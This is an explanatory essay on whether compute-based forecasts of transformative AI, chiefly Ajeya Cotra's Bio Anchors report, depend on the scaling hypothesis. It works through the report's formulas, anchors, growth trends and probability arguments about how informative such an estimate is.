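# Do compute-based forecasts of transformative AI depend on the scaling hypothesis?

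## How a compute-based forecast produces a date

A compute-based forecast starts from an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI system. The forecaster then projects how much computation developers will be able to pay for each year, and looks for the year in which they could pay for enough. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI.

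In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra traced compute-based forecasting to the 1990s and to writers such as Ray Kurzweil. They estimated the computing power of the human brain, extrapolated the falling price of computing, and expected human-level AI roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks these forecasts left out the cost of finding the right program to run on that computer. In modern machine learning, the program is found by training a neural network, which makes a very large number of attempts at a task while an algorithm adjusts it a little after each batch. Bio Anchors tries to estimate the cost of that search.

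Compute-based forecasts measure progress in computation, which has a clear unit, the arithmetic operation. One could instead plot what AI systems can do and extend the line, but Cotra told Filan that nobody agrees on what to plot. She had heard people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away, and also that AI had solved vision, hearing and language, so it was a couple of years away.

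### What the forecast is about

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra measures this effect by economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and TAI would make it grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years. Because this definition doesn't specify the kind of software, Cotra estimates the cost of something narrower, a transformative model. This is a single trained model that would cause the acceleration if people ran many copies of it throughout the economy. She uses the year in which a developer could afford to train such a model as a proxy for the year of TAI. TAI could arrive earlier than this if a collection of cheaper, specialised systems transformed the economy first, or later if developers lacked suitable data or training environments.

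A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. (FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a machine's speed.) The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and write 1e24 for a 1 followed by 24 zeros. GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train.

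### The training requirement

One half of the model is the 2020 training requirement: the least compute that would train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work on them. Holding the methods fixed at one date keeps later improvements out of this number, so that Cotra can account for them separately. Nobody can look the requirement up, because nobody has trained such a model. Cotra takes the human brain as her point of comparison, and her main estimates use this formula:

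training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation that the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model needs to process as much material as a person processes in one second, and for a language model that material is three or four words. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had given a central estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second. He reasoned that the brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Cotra raises his estimate by one order of magnitude overall, to 1e16. She adds about two orders of magnitude because human artefacts tend to be less efficient than their evolved counterparts, as cameras are compared with eyes, and subtracts one because a transformative model could do without some of what a human brain does.

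P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, so a model with an F of 1e16 would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Her central estimate is 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in the human brain.

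The product K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. It comes from a scaling law, a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and its size, data and training compute. Cotra puts α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data. K is a constant, about 1,700 in an example she works through. With these values, a model with 3e14 parameters needs roughly 6.5e14 data points, or two per parameter. Cotra took the exponent largely from 2020 measurements. Participants in the discussion of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that a 2022 result known as Chinchilla put it at 1. One of them gives a ratio of about thirty words or word fragments per parameter, and at that ratio the same model would need about an order of magnitude more data.

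The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Each such period is one data point. A language model that guesses the next word gets feedback immediately. A program that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game, a mathematics student may work for an hour before checking the answer, and an animal under natural selection takes years to reproduce or fail to. Each data point requires F × H compute, so training compute grows in proportion to H. Moving from a horizon of one second to one year multiplies it by about thirty million.

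Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She takes long horizons seriously because a model that could step into arbitrary jobs, or do the hardest parts of science, would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and ordinary training is nowhere near that efficient. GPT-3 went through about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person for almost any job that involves language. Developers might therefore have to train a model to be good at learning, which researchers call meta-learning. It could then take months or years of experience to see which of two candidate models learns better.

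This could be too pessimistic for several reasons. Many long tasks break up into short ones. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's layman's summary of Bio Anchors, gives the example of an essay, which a model can write by repeatedly producing a good next sentence without ever training on whole essays. Human judges can also reward a sensible step long before its consequences arrive, and skills learned over short stretches may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat human players with a training horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

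A calculation in Cotra's report shows that the effective horizon depends heavily on how training data is divided among skills with different horizons. Suppose a fixed fraction of the data can go to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is then 4.4 years if the fraction is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it is 0.8.

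Cotra divides horizons into short (one second to about 17 minutes), medium (from there to about 12 days) and long (from there to about 32 years). Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year. With the central values above, the formula gives roughly 2e32, 2e35 and 2e38 FLOP for these midpoints. Cotra uses probability distributions over the inputs instead of single values, and her medians are lower, at about 1e31 FLOP for short horizons, 3e34 for medium and 1e38 for long.

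She also applies the formula to a smaller case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, which she estimates would cost $200 million. She therefore considers the absence of such a model by 2020 weak evidence that the methods of the time could not produce one.

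### The six anchors

An anchor is a biological quantity from which an estimate of the compute requirement starts. Cotra uses six. Three of them, the neural network anchors, apply the formula with a short, medium or long horizon. She gives the following medians.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment because today's models learn less efficiently than people. | 1e28 |
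| Neural network, short horizon | The model runs on about as much computation as a brain, with one order of magnitude added, and gets feedback within seconds or minutes. | 1e31 |
| Genome | The model also runs on brain-like computation but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (about 7.5e8). Each data point takes a year or more. | 3e33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes hours or days. | 3e34 |
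| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes months or years. | 1e38 |
| Evolution | Training takes about as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. | 1e41 |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 1e24 FLOP in all. Cotra multiplies this by about a thousand, because the models of 2020 already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and arrives at 1e27. She then makes a correction to all six anchors that affects this one most. DeepMind had already used 1e23 FLOP to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and if that were enough, some company would presumably have trained a transformative model by then. She therefore sets the probability of anything below that level to about zero and lowers the probability of levels from there up to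 1e27, by less as the level rises. This moves the lifetime median up to 1e28.

The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. Each anchor also has a wide spread, and Cotra told Filan that the combined estimate covers about 22 orders of magnitude. How useful such an estimate is depends on how fast the affordable amount of compute grows.

### What developers can afford

When Karnofsky wrote his summary in 2021, training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months would have cost something like a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world. Bio Anchors yields a date because Cotra expects three trends to close the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, sets them out in a summary of the report:

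- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and levels off once it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
- Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance every two to three years, up to a limit that differs from anchor to anchor. (This pace proved much too slow.)

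Cheaper chips and bigger budgets let developers use more physical computation, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Forecasters combine the two in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If the largest training run doubles in size and algorithms need half as much computation for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. The base year here is 2020, so effective compute is in the same unit as the 2020 training requirement and forecasters can compare the two directly.

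### Where the two lines cross

Suppose training transformative AI requires 1e34 FLOP, the largest training run so far used 1e24, and effective compute grows fourfold every year. The gap is a factor of 1e10, or ten orders of magnitude. Fourfold growth covers log₁₀ 4, or about 0.602, orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes 10 ÷ 0.602, or about 16.6 years.

The same division explains why a very uncertain requirement can still give a usable range of dates. At this rate of growth, an error of a factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by only 1.7 years. Effective compute would reach the short-horizon median of 1e31 after 11.6 years and the long-horizon median of 1e38 after 23.3, so a factor of ten million in the requirement moves the date by less than twelve years. The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate. If effective compute only doubled each year, reaching 1e34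 would take 33 years instead of 16.6.

A forecaster who does not know how much compute TAI requires spreads probability over many possible values. The chance that TAI is affordable by a given year is then the probability that the requirement is at or below the effective compute available that year. Suppose someone in 2020 had thought that 1e31, 1e34 and 1e38 were the only possible values, and equally likely. With the example's starting point and growth rate, the chance would have been zero until late 2031, one third from then until 2036, two thirds until 2043, and one after that. Cotra uses a smooth distribution instead of three values, so her probability rises gradually.

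Nearly all the spread in her forecast therefore comes from the compute requirement. In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident because it gives quantities such as the halving time of compute prices a single fixed value. This objection is serious because the date depends strongly on the growth rate.

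The 2020 forecast gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The probability climbs slowly after 2052 partly because the three trends have limits, and effective compute cannot keep multiplying once prices stop falling and spending reaches its ceiling. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and when she released the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". Two years later she had moved her median to about 2040. The training requirement contains the assumption about current methods, because a probability distribution over amounts of compute can include the right answer only if some amount would train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.

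## What the scaling hypothesis claims

People often call this assumption the scaling hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten, for example, credits Bio Anchors with having "nailed the scaling hypothesis". But the name covers several claims, and a person can accept one and reject another. Some are too weak to give a date for transformative AI, and at least one is stronger than a compute-based forecast needs.

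### Scaling laws and the bitter lesson

A scaling law is a measured relationship between a network's prediction error, called the loss, and the compute used to train it. Developers compute the loss on test data that the network has not seen, to check that it has learned something general instead of memorising its examples. When researchers plot this test loss against training compute C, the points lie close to a power law, loss = a × C^k, where k is negative. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, a manuscript on the PhilSci Archive, cite early measurements on images, language and audio in which k lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Developers use these laws to compare designs on small models before they pay for a large one.

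In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) works through the scaling law for GPT-3 and its smaller versions. The fitted formula for loss is 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (about 8.6e19 FLOP each). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more compute would lower the loss to about 1.24. Branwen writes that he doesn't know what a model with that loss could do and has not heard of anyone who does.

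The loss is an average over text that is mostly easy to predict, so gaining an important ability can lower it very little. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which a woman called Janelle ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Always picking the right pronoun, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

A scaling law therefore predicts human-level ability only if the curve continues well beyond the measured range and models at some point on it have that ability. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a note based on practical experience of training models, says that even the everyday version of the hypothesis, that a bigger model trained with more compute gets better, is less simple than people now assume.

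Rich Sutton concludes in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have ended up far more effective than methods built on human knowledge of a particular task. He attributes this to the falling price of computation, which most researchers ignore because it changes little during a single project. Chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all fit the pattern.

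Sutton's lesson is a comparison between kinds of method, and the better kind may still fall short of human-level ability. The lesson also isn't specific to deep learning. If researchers replaced neural networks in 2035 with another general method that used even more computation, that would be further support for the lesson, but a forecast based on the methods of 2020 might have been about the wrong methods.

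### Branwen's strong and weak forms

Branwen published his essay in May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3. The model was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen took this as support for what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as the self-attention used in transformers (GPT-3's family of networks), they can simply train ever larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Such behaviour would emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on a sufficiently large and varied set of problems.

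He traces how a language model improves during training. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7 bits. Near that level, the model has already learned the easy regularities, and its remaining errors come from passages where prediction depends on knowing what causes what, who in a story is still alive, or what somebody is plotting. He concludes that a model that predicted text as well as a person does would have to understand such things.

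Branwen admits that this argument had never convinced him, because it doesn't show that training would get that far in practice. Computer scientists know of other algorithms that would solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Training might require more text than exists. The models might have to be 100 orders of magnitude larger. They might need a different architecture to handle abstraction, in which case existing ones would level off at poor performance regardless of spending. After GPT-3, he came to believe that the approach worked, but the possibilities he lists are still useful examples of how a scaling hypothesis can be false.

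Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for the view he attributes to DeepMind at the time. On this view, artificial general intelligence requires researchers to find the right algorithms, in effect by reproducing a mammalian brain module by module. Each module would need a lot of compute and would improve with scale, and a human-level system would be a larger version of a rat-level one. The strong and weak forms disagree about whether anyone has to invent new algorithms, so the strong form does not include the weak one, despite the labels. This disagreement is what matters for a forecast that holds the methods of 2020 fixed. Neither form specifies how much compute is needed, and Branwen's strong form mentions only a scale that was out of reach when he wrote.

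### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" and "strong" for a different pair of claims. Their weak version is the scaling law stated as a general truth, namely that test loss falls as a power law of training compute. They consider it easy to falsify, since the loss might flatten out as compute increases. They also consider it uninteresting by itself, because people care about the loss only if lowering it brings new abilities.

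Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls. Following a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, they call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly and nobody can easily predict when. The strong version rests on what they call the compression hypothesis, the idea that a model can predict unseen data well only by building a compact simulation of whatever produced the data. They find some support for this idea. For example, a language model trained on the board game Othello forms an internal representation of the board that affects its moves.

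They argue that nobody can falsify the strong version in its present form. If its proponents don't have to say in advance which abilities will emerge, they can count any new ability as evidence for it and can always say that a missing one may appear in the next model. Cognitive scientists also talk about emergent abilities, but they start from abilities that people are known to have and try to explain how simpler processes produce them, so their theories can be falsified.

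Some sudden jumps may also result from how answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the apparent jump in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared when they replaced an all-or-nothing score with one that gives credit for nearly correct answers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, steady improvement on individual digits can produce a sharp rise in the score. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is right with probability p^10, which is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99.

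Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's last objection is about what the tests measure. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is a reason to think the tests measure a common ability. Nobody has shown that language models' scores correlate in the same way, so an IQ score for a language model may mean very little.

The argument works against the strong version as they define it, because that definition makes unpredictability part of the hypothesis. Branwen admits that he cannot predict which abilities will appear at which scale, but his hypothesis would survive if somebody else learned to predict them. A forecaster avoids this vagueness by naming an outcome and an amount of compute. For example, a forecaster might claim that 1e34 FLOP, spent with 2020 methods on suitable data, would train a transformative model. A developer could refute this by spending 1e34 FLOP competently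 and getting a model that isn't transformative. The claim is untested because nobody can afford the experiment yet, but that is a much smaller fault than being untestable.

The objection about measurement also matters less here than for claims about reasoning or understanding. Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, which economists can measure without settling what an AI system's test scores mean. The objection still applies to anyone who cites such scores as evidence that transformative AI is getting close.

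### Existence, price and route

Dividing the hypothesis into three claims about compute is more useful for forecasting. The labels below are not standard, but people on both sides of the debate make all three claims.

- **Existence version:** some finite amount of compute, however large, would yield transformative AI with current methods.
- **Priced version:** an amount of compute within the forecaster's stated range would yield transformative AI with current methods.
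- **Route version:** transformative AI will in fact be built by scaling current methods.

Let R be the 2020 training requirement, and treat R as infinite if no amount of compute would be enough. The existence version is the claim that R is finite. The priced version is the claim that R is no larger than U, the top of the forecaster's range. The priced version implies the existence version, but not the reverse, because R could be finite and far above U. The strength of the priced version depends on U, so a forecaster whose range stops at 1e30 FLOP is making a much stronger claim than one whose range stops at 1e41.

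A probability distribution over R assigns a probability to both claims. For each amount C, it gives the probability that R is at most C. As C grows without limit, this probability approaches the probability of the existence version, which need not be 100%. For example, someone might assign 95% to the existence version but only 60% to the claim that R is below 1e41.

The route version is a prediction about what developers will do, and it doesn't follow from the priced version. Suppose R is 1e34 and somebody discovers a different kind of algorithm that needs only 1e29. Developers would use it and reach transformative AI years before they could afford 1e34. The priced version would be true, since the old methods would have worked with 1e34, but the route version would be false. Conversely, if a forecaster's range stops at 1e30 and developers succeed by scaling current methods to 1e33, the route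 version is true and that forecaster's priced version is false.

The three versions also differ in what would refute them. What actually happens will settle the route version. A large enough failed training run would refute the priced version. No failed run could refute the existence version, because a larger run might still succeed, but a theoretical proof that the methods level off would refute it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint about unfalsifiable claims therefore fits the existence version better than the other two.

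People easily confuse whether any amount of compute would be enough for transformative AI with how much it would take. This happened in a 2022 online discussion of Gato, a single transformer that DeepMind had trained on several hundred different tasks. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he was more willing than Open Philanthropy to say that one could literally scale up 2020 algorithms and get transformative AI. Another participant took this to be partly a claim about how much compute would be needed. He thought the medium-horizon anchor and everything above it involved so much compute that they amounted to a search for new algorithms, and he found it odd to say anyone "could" scale that far.

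Shah replied that he meant only that "some obscene amount of compute" would be enough, given the necessary data and some engineering. The engineering could include tuning a training run's settings, but nothing on the scale of inventing the transformer. Shah added that before Bio Anchors he would have found it hard to put a number on the compute required. Adding that number turns his claim, which is the existence version of the hypothesis, into a quantitative one.

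He counted all three neural network anchors, including the long-horizon one, as scaling up 2020 algorithms. He counted a rerun of evolution as scaling if the simulated animals were neural networks trained by gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting parameters a little at a time), but not if a program made random changes to a string of artificial DNA and kept those that helped.

### Hard cases for "current methods"

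All three versions contain the phrase "current methods", but its meaning isn't fully settled. Cotra allows a few years of work on the methods of 2020, while Shah allows tuning but not a new architecture. Four cases test what counts as a current method.

Suppose a transformer of the 2020 type would become transformative after 1e60 FLOP of training. The scaling hypothesis is then true if it claims only that current methods are enough in principle. Cotra's highest anchor, the evolution anchor, has a median of 1e41 FLOP. 1e60 is ten billion billion times as much, and nobody will train a model on that scale. For any forecaster whose range stops anywhere near Cotra's, the hypothesis is therefore false if it claims that current methods are enough with an amount of compute in that range. An enthusiast and a sceptic could agree on all these technical facts and still disagree about whether "scaling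 works".

The case also shows why the existence version has to specify the method. With no limit on compute, one could simulate the physics of a planet and wait for intelligent life to evolve. Shah accepts that this would work in principle, given knowledge of the starting conditions, which nobody has, and far more compute than the evolution anchor. If "current methods" included such brute force, the existence version would be almost trivially true and have nothing to do with deep learning.

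**A transformer trained by reinforcement learning, with long reasoning at run time.** In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and the training algorithm strengthens those that earn a reward. Developers can use this to train a language model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Cotra described the ingredients of this method in 2020, although some might call it new because GPT-3 did not use it. She suggested that developers could train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, string many steps together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to imitate the result directly. She compared this to how DeepMind had trained its game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and MuZero. In the same year, Branwen imagined a much larger transformer at the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks, such as coding. If a system like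 this turned out to be transformative, it would be fair to conclude that the methods of 2020, with a few years of work, had been enough.

It is also unclear which compute to count. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that scaling now includes the compute spent on a model after training (quoted in Willison 2024). A training requirement counts the reasoning a model does during training but not the reasoning it does for its users. Suppose a system needed 1e22 FLOP of reasoning to do an hour's worth of human work. At about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the price Cotra uses for 2020, that hour would cost $100,000. The model could be affordable to train but too expensive to run for it to be transformative, so a version of the hypothesis that specifies only training compute would leave out some of the compute required.

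**A system with a separate memory module.** Suppose the first transformative system is a large transformer attached to a memory that it learns to write to and consult months later. The memory might be an ordinary database that the model searches, which looks like engineering, or a new kind of trainable component with its own learning algorithm, which is closer to inventing an architecture. Either way, whether current methods would have been enough depends on what a plain transformer would have done with more compute, not on the number of new parts. If it would have reached the same level at a hundred times the cost, the module saved money, and the priced version may well be true. If its performance would have levelled off for lack of memory, the existence version is false, even if the transformer accounts for 99% of the finished system.

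The same question arises about the transformer. Branwen thinks that recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, would probably have worked as well, and that the transformer mostly made the same results possible with less compute. This is hard to test, because once a more efficient design exists, nobody has a reason to run the experiment that would show whether the older one could have caught up. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the finished system confirmed Branwen's strong hypothesis or came from the module-by-module progress that he attributed to DeepMind, and they might never be able to settle it.

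If developers find a method next year that needs a thousandth of the compute and use it to build transformative AI, the route version is false, or at least doubtful if the method is closely related to the old ones. The priced version is unaffected, because a later discovery cannot change the 2020 training requirement. In Cotra's model, the discovery counts as unusually large algorithmic progress. A thousandfold saving is about ten halvings, which would take 20 to 30 years at the pace she assumed. With the fourfold annual growth in effective compute used in the earlier example, the saving would bring the date forward by five years.

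The description of this case already presupposes the existence version. A new method can need a thousandth of the compute that the old methods need only if the old methods could produce transformative AI with some finite amount. If they could never produce it, the ratio is undefined, and the new method has supplied something that more compute could not.

### What Bio Anchors needs

Bio Anchors needs more than the existence version of the scaling hypothesis, which would hold even if transformative AI required 1e60 FLOP, a requirement that gives no useful date. According to Shah's summary, the report's key assumption is that a trained model that uses about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. Combined with estimates of training data and horizon length, this assumption gives an estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI, which Cotra can compare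 with what developers can afford. Her dates therefore depend on assigning some probability to a version of the hypothesis that specifies how much compute is enough.

Compute-based forecasts don't need the claim that developers will reach transformative AI by scaling, and Cotra doesn't assert it. She argues that her estimate can remain useful even if developers take another path, because by the time they can afford the expensive path she considers, somebody will plausibly have taken either that path or a cheaper one.

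## When an estimate is informative although its assumption may be false

Cotra's point about cheaper paths is one reason to keep using an estimate whose assumption may be false. Elementary probability gives another, which holds whichever path developers take.

An estimate is informative if learning it should change the probability that a reasonable forecaster gives to transformative AI by some date. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, and the forecaster doesn't have to be sure of its assumptions. But whether it is informative depends on what the forecaster already thinks. Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, writes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Bio Anchors is mainly for people who start from the conventional view that transformative AI is nowhere near. If someone expects transformative AI soon for unrelated reasons, he doesn't think the report gives them an argument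 for changing their mind. One commenter on his reply had already revised their views in response to the GPT models and found nothing in the report that called for a further change.

Cotra told Filan that, before her report, people's views tended to fall into two groups. Some followed Kurzweil's reasoning and thought human-level AI could arrive any day. Others thought deep learning could not get there, so it was perhaps 70 years off. Her report gave them a reason to put more probability on dates in between, because the search for the right program could be expensive yet become affordable within a few decades. She described her own uncertainty as ranging from about 10 to 80 years, rather than from one to a thousand.

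### The two branches

Let S be the priced version of the scaling hypothesis, that current methods would be enough with an amount of compute in the forecaster's range. The law of total probability then gives, for any date t:

P(TAI by t) = P(S) × P(TAI by t | S) + P(not S) × P(TAI by t | not S)

The vertical bar means "given that". The forecaster works out the chance of transformative AI by that date if S is true and the chance if S is false, then averages the two, weighting each by how likely its case is.

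Now suppose that an estimate of the training requirement could come out either low or high. The gap between the forecast after a low estimate and the forecast after a high one measures how much the estimate matters. If learning the estimate leaves P(S) unchanged, the formula gives:

gap = P(S) × (gap if S is true) + P(not S) × (gap if S is false)

Suppose also that the estimate carries no information about transformative AI if S is false. The last term is then zero, and the estimate is uninformative when P(S) is zero or when it would change nothing even if S were true. Otherwise it is informative, though perhaps only slightly.

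Both simplifications can fail. The estimate may matter even if S is false, since compute is also an input to finding new methods. It could then be uninformative only if the two terms happened to cancel. A high estimate may also lower P(S) by making it more likely that the true requirement lies above the forecaster's range, which would make the estimate informative too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky comes close to arguing that Bio Anchors is worthless in this sense. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, he calls the assumption that the architecture can work at all "probably false", and he expects Cotra's estimates to be wildly inapplicable to whatever method first produces human-level AI. The first claim implies that P(S) is small, and the second implies that the gap is zero if S is false. Together they leave the estimate with little value, though still some, because "probably false" doesn't mean that P(S)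 is zero. Karnofsky answers that a slightly modified version of the assumption seems to him "tentative and probably true". Much of their disagreement is therefore about the size of P(S).

Yudkowsky also gives the human brain's power use, about 20 watts, as an example of a resource estimate that is correct but useless. Nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once technology can supply a computer with 20 watts, so learning the figure changes no one's forecast. Karnofsky replies that he would be interested in a power-based forecast if AI improved systematically as it used more power, if the power available were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and if AI had shown roughly insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power. He prefers to measure computation because he would expect extra power to help mainly by allowing more computation. As his reply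 shows, the gap under S depends on having a reason to think that performance follows the resource, and on developers not already having plenty of it.

### How fast the value falls

An invented example shows how much the usefulness of an estimate depends on P(S). Suppose that if S is true, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 is 90% given a low estimate of the training requirement and 10% given a high one. If S is false, the chance is 30% given either estimate. Before learning the estimate, the forecaster thinks low and high are equally likely.

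| P(S) | Forecast after a low estimate | Forecast after a high estimate | Gap | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 0.12 bits |
| 0.1 | 36% | 28% | 8 points | 0.005 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the probability of an event is p, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). The information gained is the uncertainty before learning the estimate minus the average uncertainty afterwards. When P(S) is 1, the forecaster starts with a probability of 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. Either estimate leaves about 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53. When P(S) is 0.1, the forecaster starts with a probability of 32%, which is 0.904 bits of uncertainty. Learning the estimate leaves 0.899 bits on average, so the gain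 is about 0.005.

The gap is proportional to P(S), but the information is roughly proportional to the square of P(S), so a tenfold fall in P(S) makes the gap ten times smaller and the information about a hundred times smaller.

One way to see why is to measure how much worse a forecaster would score by ignoring the estimate. A common scoring rule counts transformative AI by 2050 as 1 and its absence as 0, and penalizes the forecaster by the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. Under this rule, using the wrong probability adds the square of the error to the average penalty. When P(S) is 0.1, someone who ignores the estimate stays at 32% when the right forecast is 36% or 28%. This four-point error adds 0.04², or 0.0016. When P(S) is 1, the error is 40 points and adds 0.16. The more doubtful the assumption, the smaller the error that the estimate corrects, and the added penalty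 shrinks with the square of that error.

A decision-maker may care mainly about whether a forecast crosses a threshold. Cotra told Filan that the biggest threshold for Open Philanthropy was whether there was a compelling case that transformative AI had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the organisation would put more money into risks from AI and could bet on which institutions and architectures would matter. If it had found no plausible story for transformative AI within 30 years, slower and broader work, such as work with high-school students, would have become more attractive.

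In the invented example, a funder who acts only above 50% would act after a low estimate if P(S) were 0.5. If P(S) were 0.1, that funder would not act after either estimate, so learning the estimate would have no value to them. A funder with a threshold of 30% would still act at 36% and not at 28%, so even 0.005 bits of information can change a decision, but only if the funder's probability was already close to the threshold.

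### When the argument itself may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same law to reports on possible catastrophes. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated that chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is:

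P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The last term is then one in a million, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

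They think a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. A study of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received the same scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are not bad enough to retract. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The safety case did contain a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody could have observed Earth's destruction afterwards.

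*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure from Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. He spoke of a probability below 1e-40 that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a small probability for the event itself.

Ord and his co-authors point out that their correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. Most of the probabilities in a compute-based forecast are moderate, but the correction still matters for them because nobody can claim that the chance of S being false is only one in a thousand.

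Suppose a forecaster puts P(S) at 0.7, and substitute S for A in the formula. If the chance of transformative AI by some early date is 0.1% when S is true and 1% when S is false, because a different method might arrive first, the overall chance is 0.37%, nearly four times the figure under S. By a middle date the chances are 50% and 30%, and the overall chance is 44%, only slightly below the figure under S. By a late date they are 98% and 60%, so the overall chance is about 87%, and the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived rises from 2% under S to 13%. Doubt about S therefore has the largest proportional effect where the forecast under S is closest to 0% or 100%, and it can raise or lower the forecast.

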